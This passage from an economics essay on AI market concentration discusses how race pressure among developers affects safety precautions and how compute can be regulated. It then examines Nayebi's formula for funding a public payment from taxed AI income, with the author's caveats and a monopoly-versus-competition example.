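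Competition can also change how each developer behaves. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could reach advanced AI sooner by taking fewer precautions. The danger could increase if there were more teams, or if each team knew how far the others had got. The closeness of the race also matters. If three developers in a tight race each took a 3% risk, the total risk would be 8.7%, more than for the eight careful developers. A developer with only a week's lead may feel that it cannot delay a release for testing, though one with a year's lead could.

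The argument for having more developers is that it spreads power. If only one company has the most capable model, no equal can check its leaders' mistakes or ambitions, and customers it refuses can't get a comparable model elsewhere. A government could also take control of one company more easily than of eight. Zingales fears overly strong states as well as overly strong firms, so easier government oversight has drawbacks as well as benefits.

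The number of developers is therefore a poor target for policy. A market with three developers whose capabilities are a week apart has little concentration of capability and strong pressure to rush, while one with eight developers and a leader two years ahead has high concentration and weak pressure to rush. Policymakers can also make oversight easier without reducing the number of developers. Akimitsu cites research by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who argue that governments can regulate compute because it is detectable, measurable and supplied through a very concentrated chain. Inspectors could track large training runs through a few chip makers and cloud companies, however many developers used them.

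### Concentrated rents and taxes

Concentration could also make it easier for governments to share the gains from AI. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to be to fund a payment to the public worth 11% of GDP, about $12,000 a year for each American adult. The answer is a multiple of today's productivity on tasks that machines can do:

threshold = ((b / (t × (1 − c)) − H / ε) / X)^σ

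Here b is the payment as a share of GDP, t is the share of AI income that the government captures, and c is the share that goes to operating costs. H is the HHI divided by 10,000, ε is the price elasticity of demand, and X depends on how many tasks machines can do and how much capital the economy has. The exponent σ, about 0.66, reflects how easily machines' work can replace people's.

Without the concentration term H / ε, the threshold is 5.6 times today's productivity if the government captures 14.5% of AI income, roughly the effective US corporate tax rate. It falls to 3.2 times if the government captures a third. Concentration also lowers the threshold, because monopoly profits add to the income the government can tax. At an elasticity of 1, the formula gives about 5.4 for eight equal firms, 4.6 for two and 3.4 for a monopoly.

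These numbers need more caveats than the paper provides. If operating costs are 60% of AI income and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, it collects 5.8 cents per dollar of AI income. Funding the payment would then take AI income equal to 190% of GDP, which is impossible because AI income is part of GDP. If the government captured one-third instead, the payment would take AI income equal to 83% of GDP, which is possible but extreme. The formula also treats H / ε as a share of the whole economy's output, when it should apply only to the AI sector. If AI sales were 5% of GDP, a monopoly would lower the threshold only from 5.6 to about 5.5.

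Current rents are also far too small to fund a payment of that size. Nvidia's operating income was $77.5 billion in the October quarter. A tax of 14.5% on four such quarters would raise about $45 billion, or 1.4% of the cost.

Nayebi does not claim that concentration makes people better off, and the earlier chip designer example shows why it may not. In that example, an integrated monopolist charges $6 for a unit of computing that costs $2 to produce. It earns $16 million in profit, while customers gain $8 million beyond what they pay. Even if the government taxed away the entire profit and gave it to customers, they would have only $24 million. If competition lowered the price to $2, customers would gain $32 million and the government would collect nothing. The comparison favours competition less for AI models, because a price equal to marginal cost would not cover the cost of training.

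Nayebi therefore recommends planning competition policy and taxation together, and notes that governments can also capture AI income through public ownership, as Norway does with oil. Relying on taxes on monopoly profits is also politically difficult, because a few very profitable companies may be easier to tax in principle but have more reason to fight the tax and more money to do it with.
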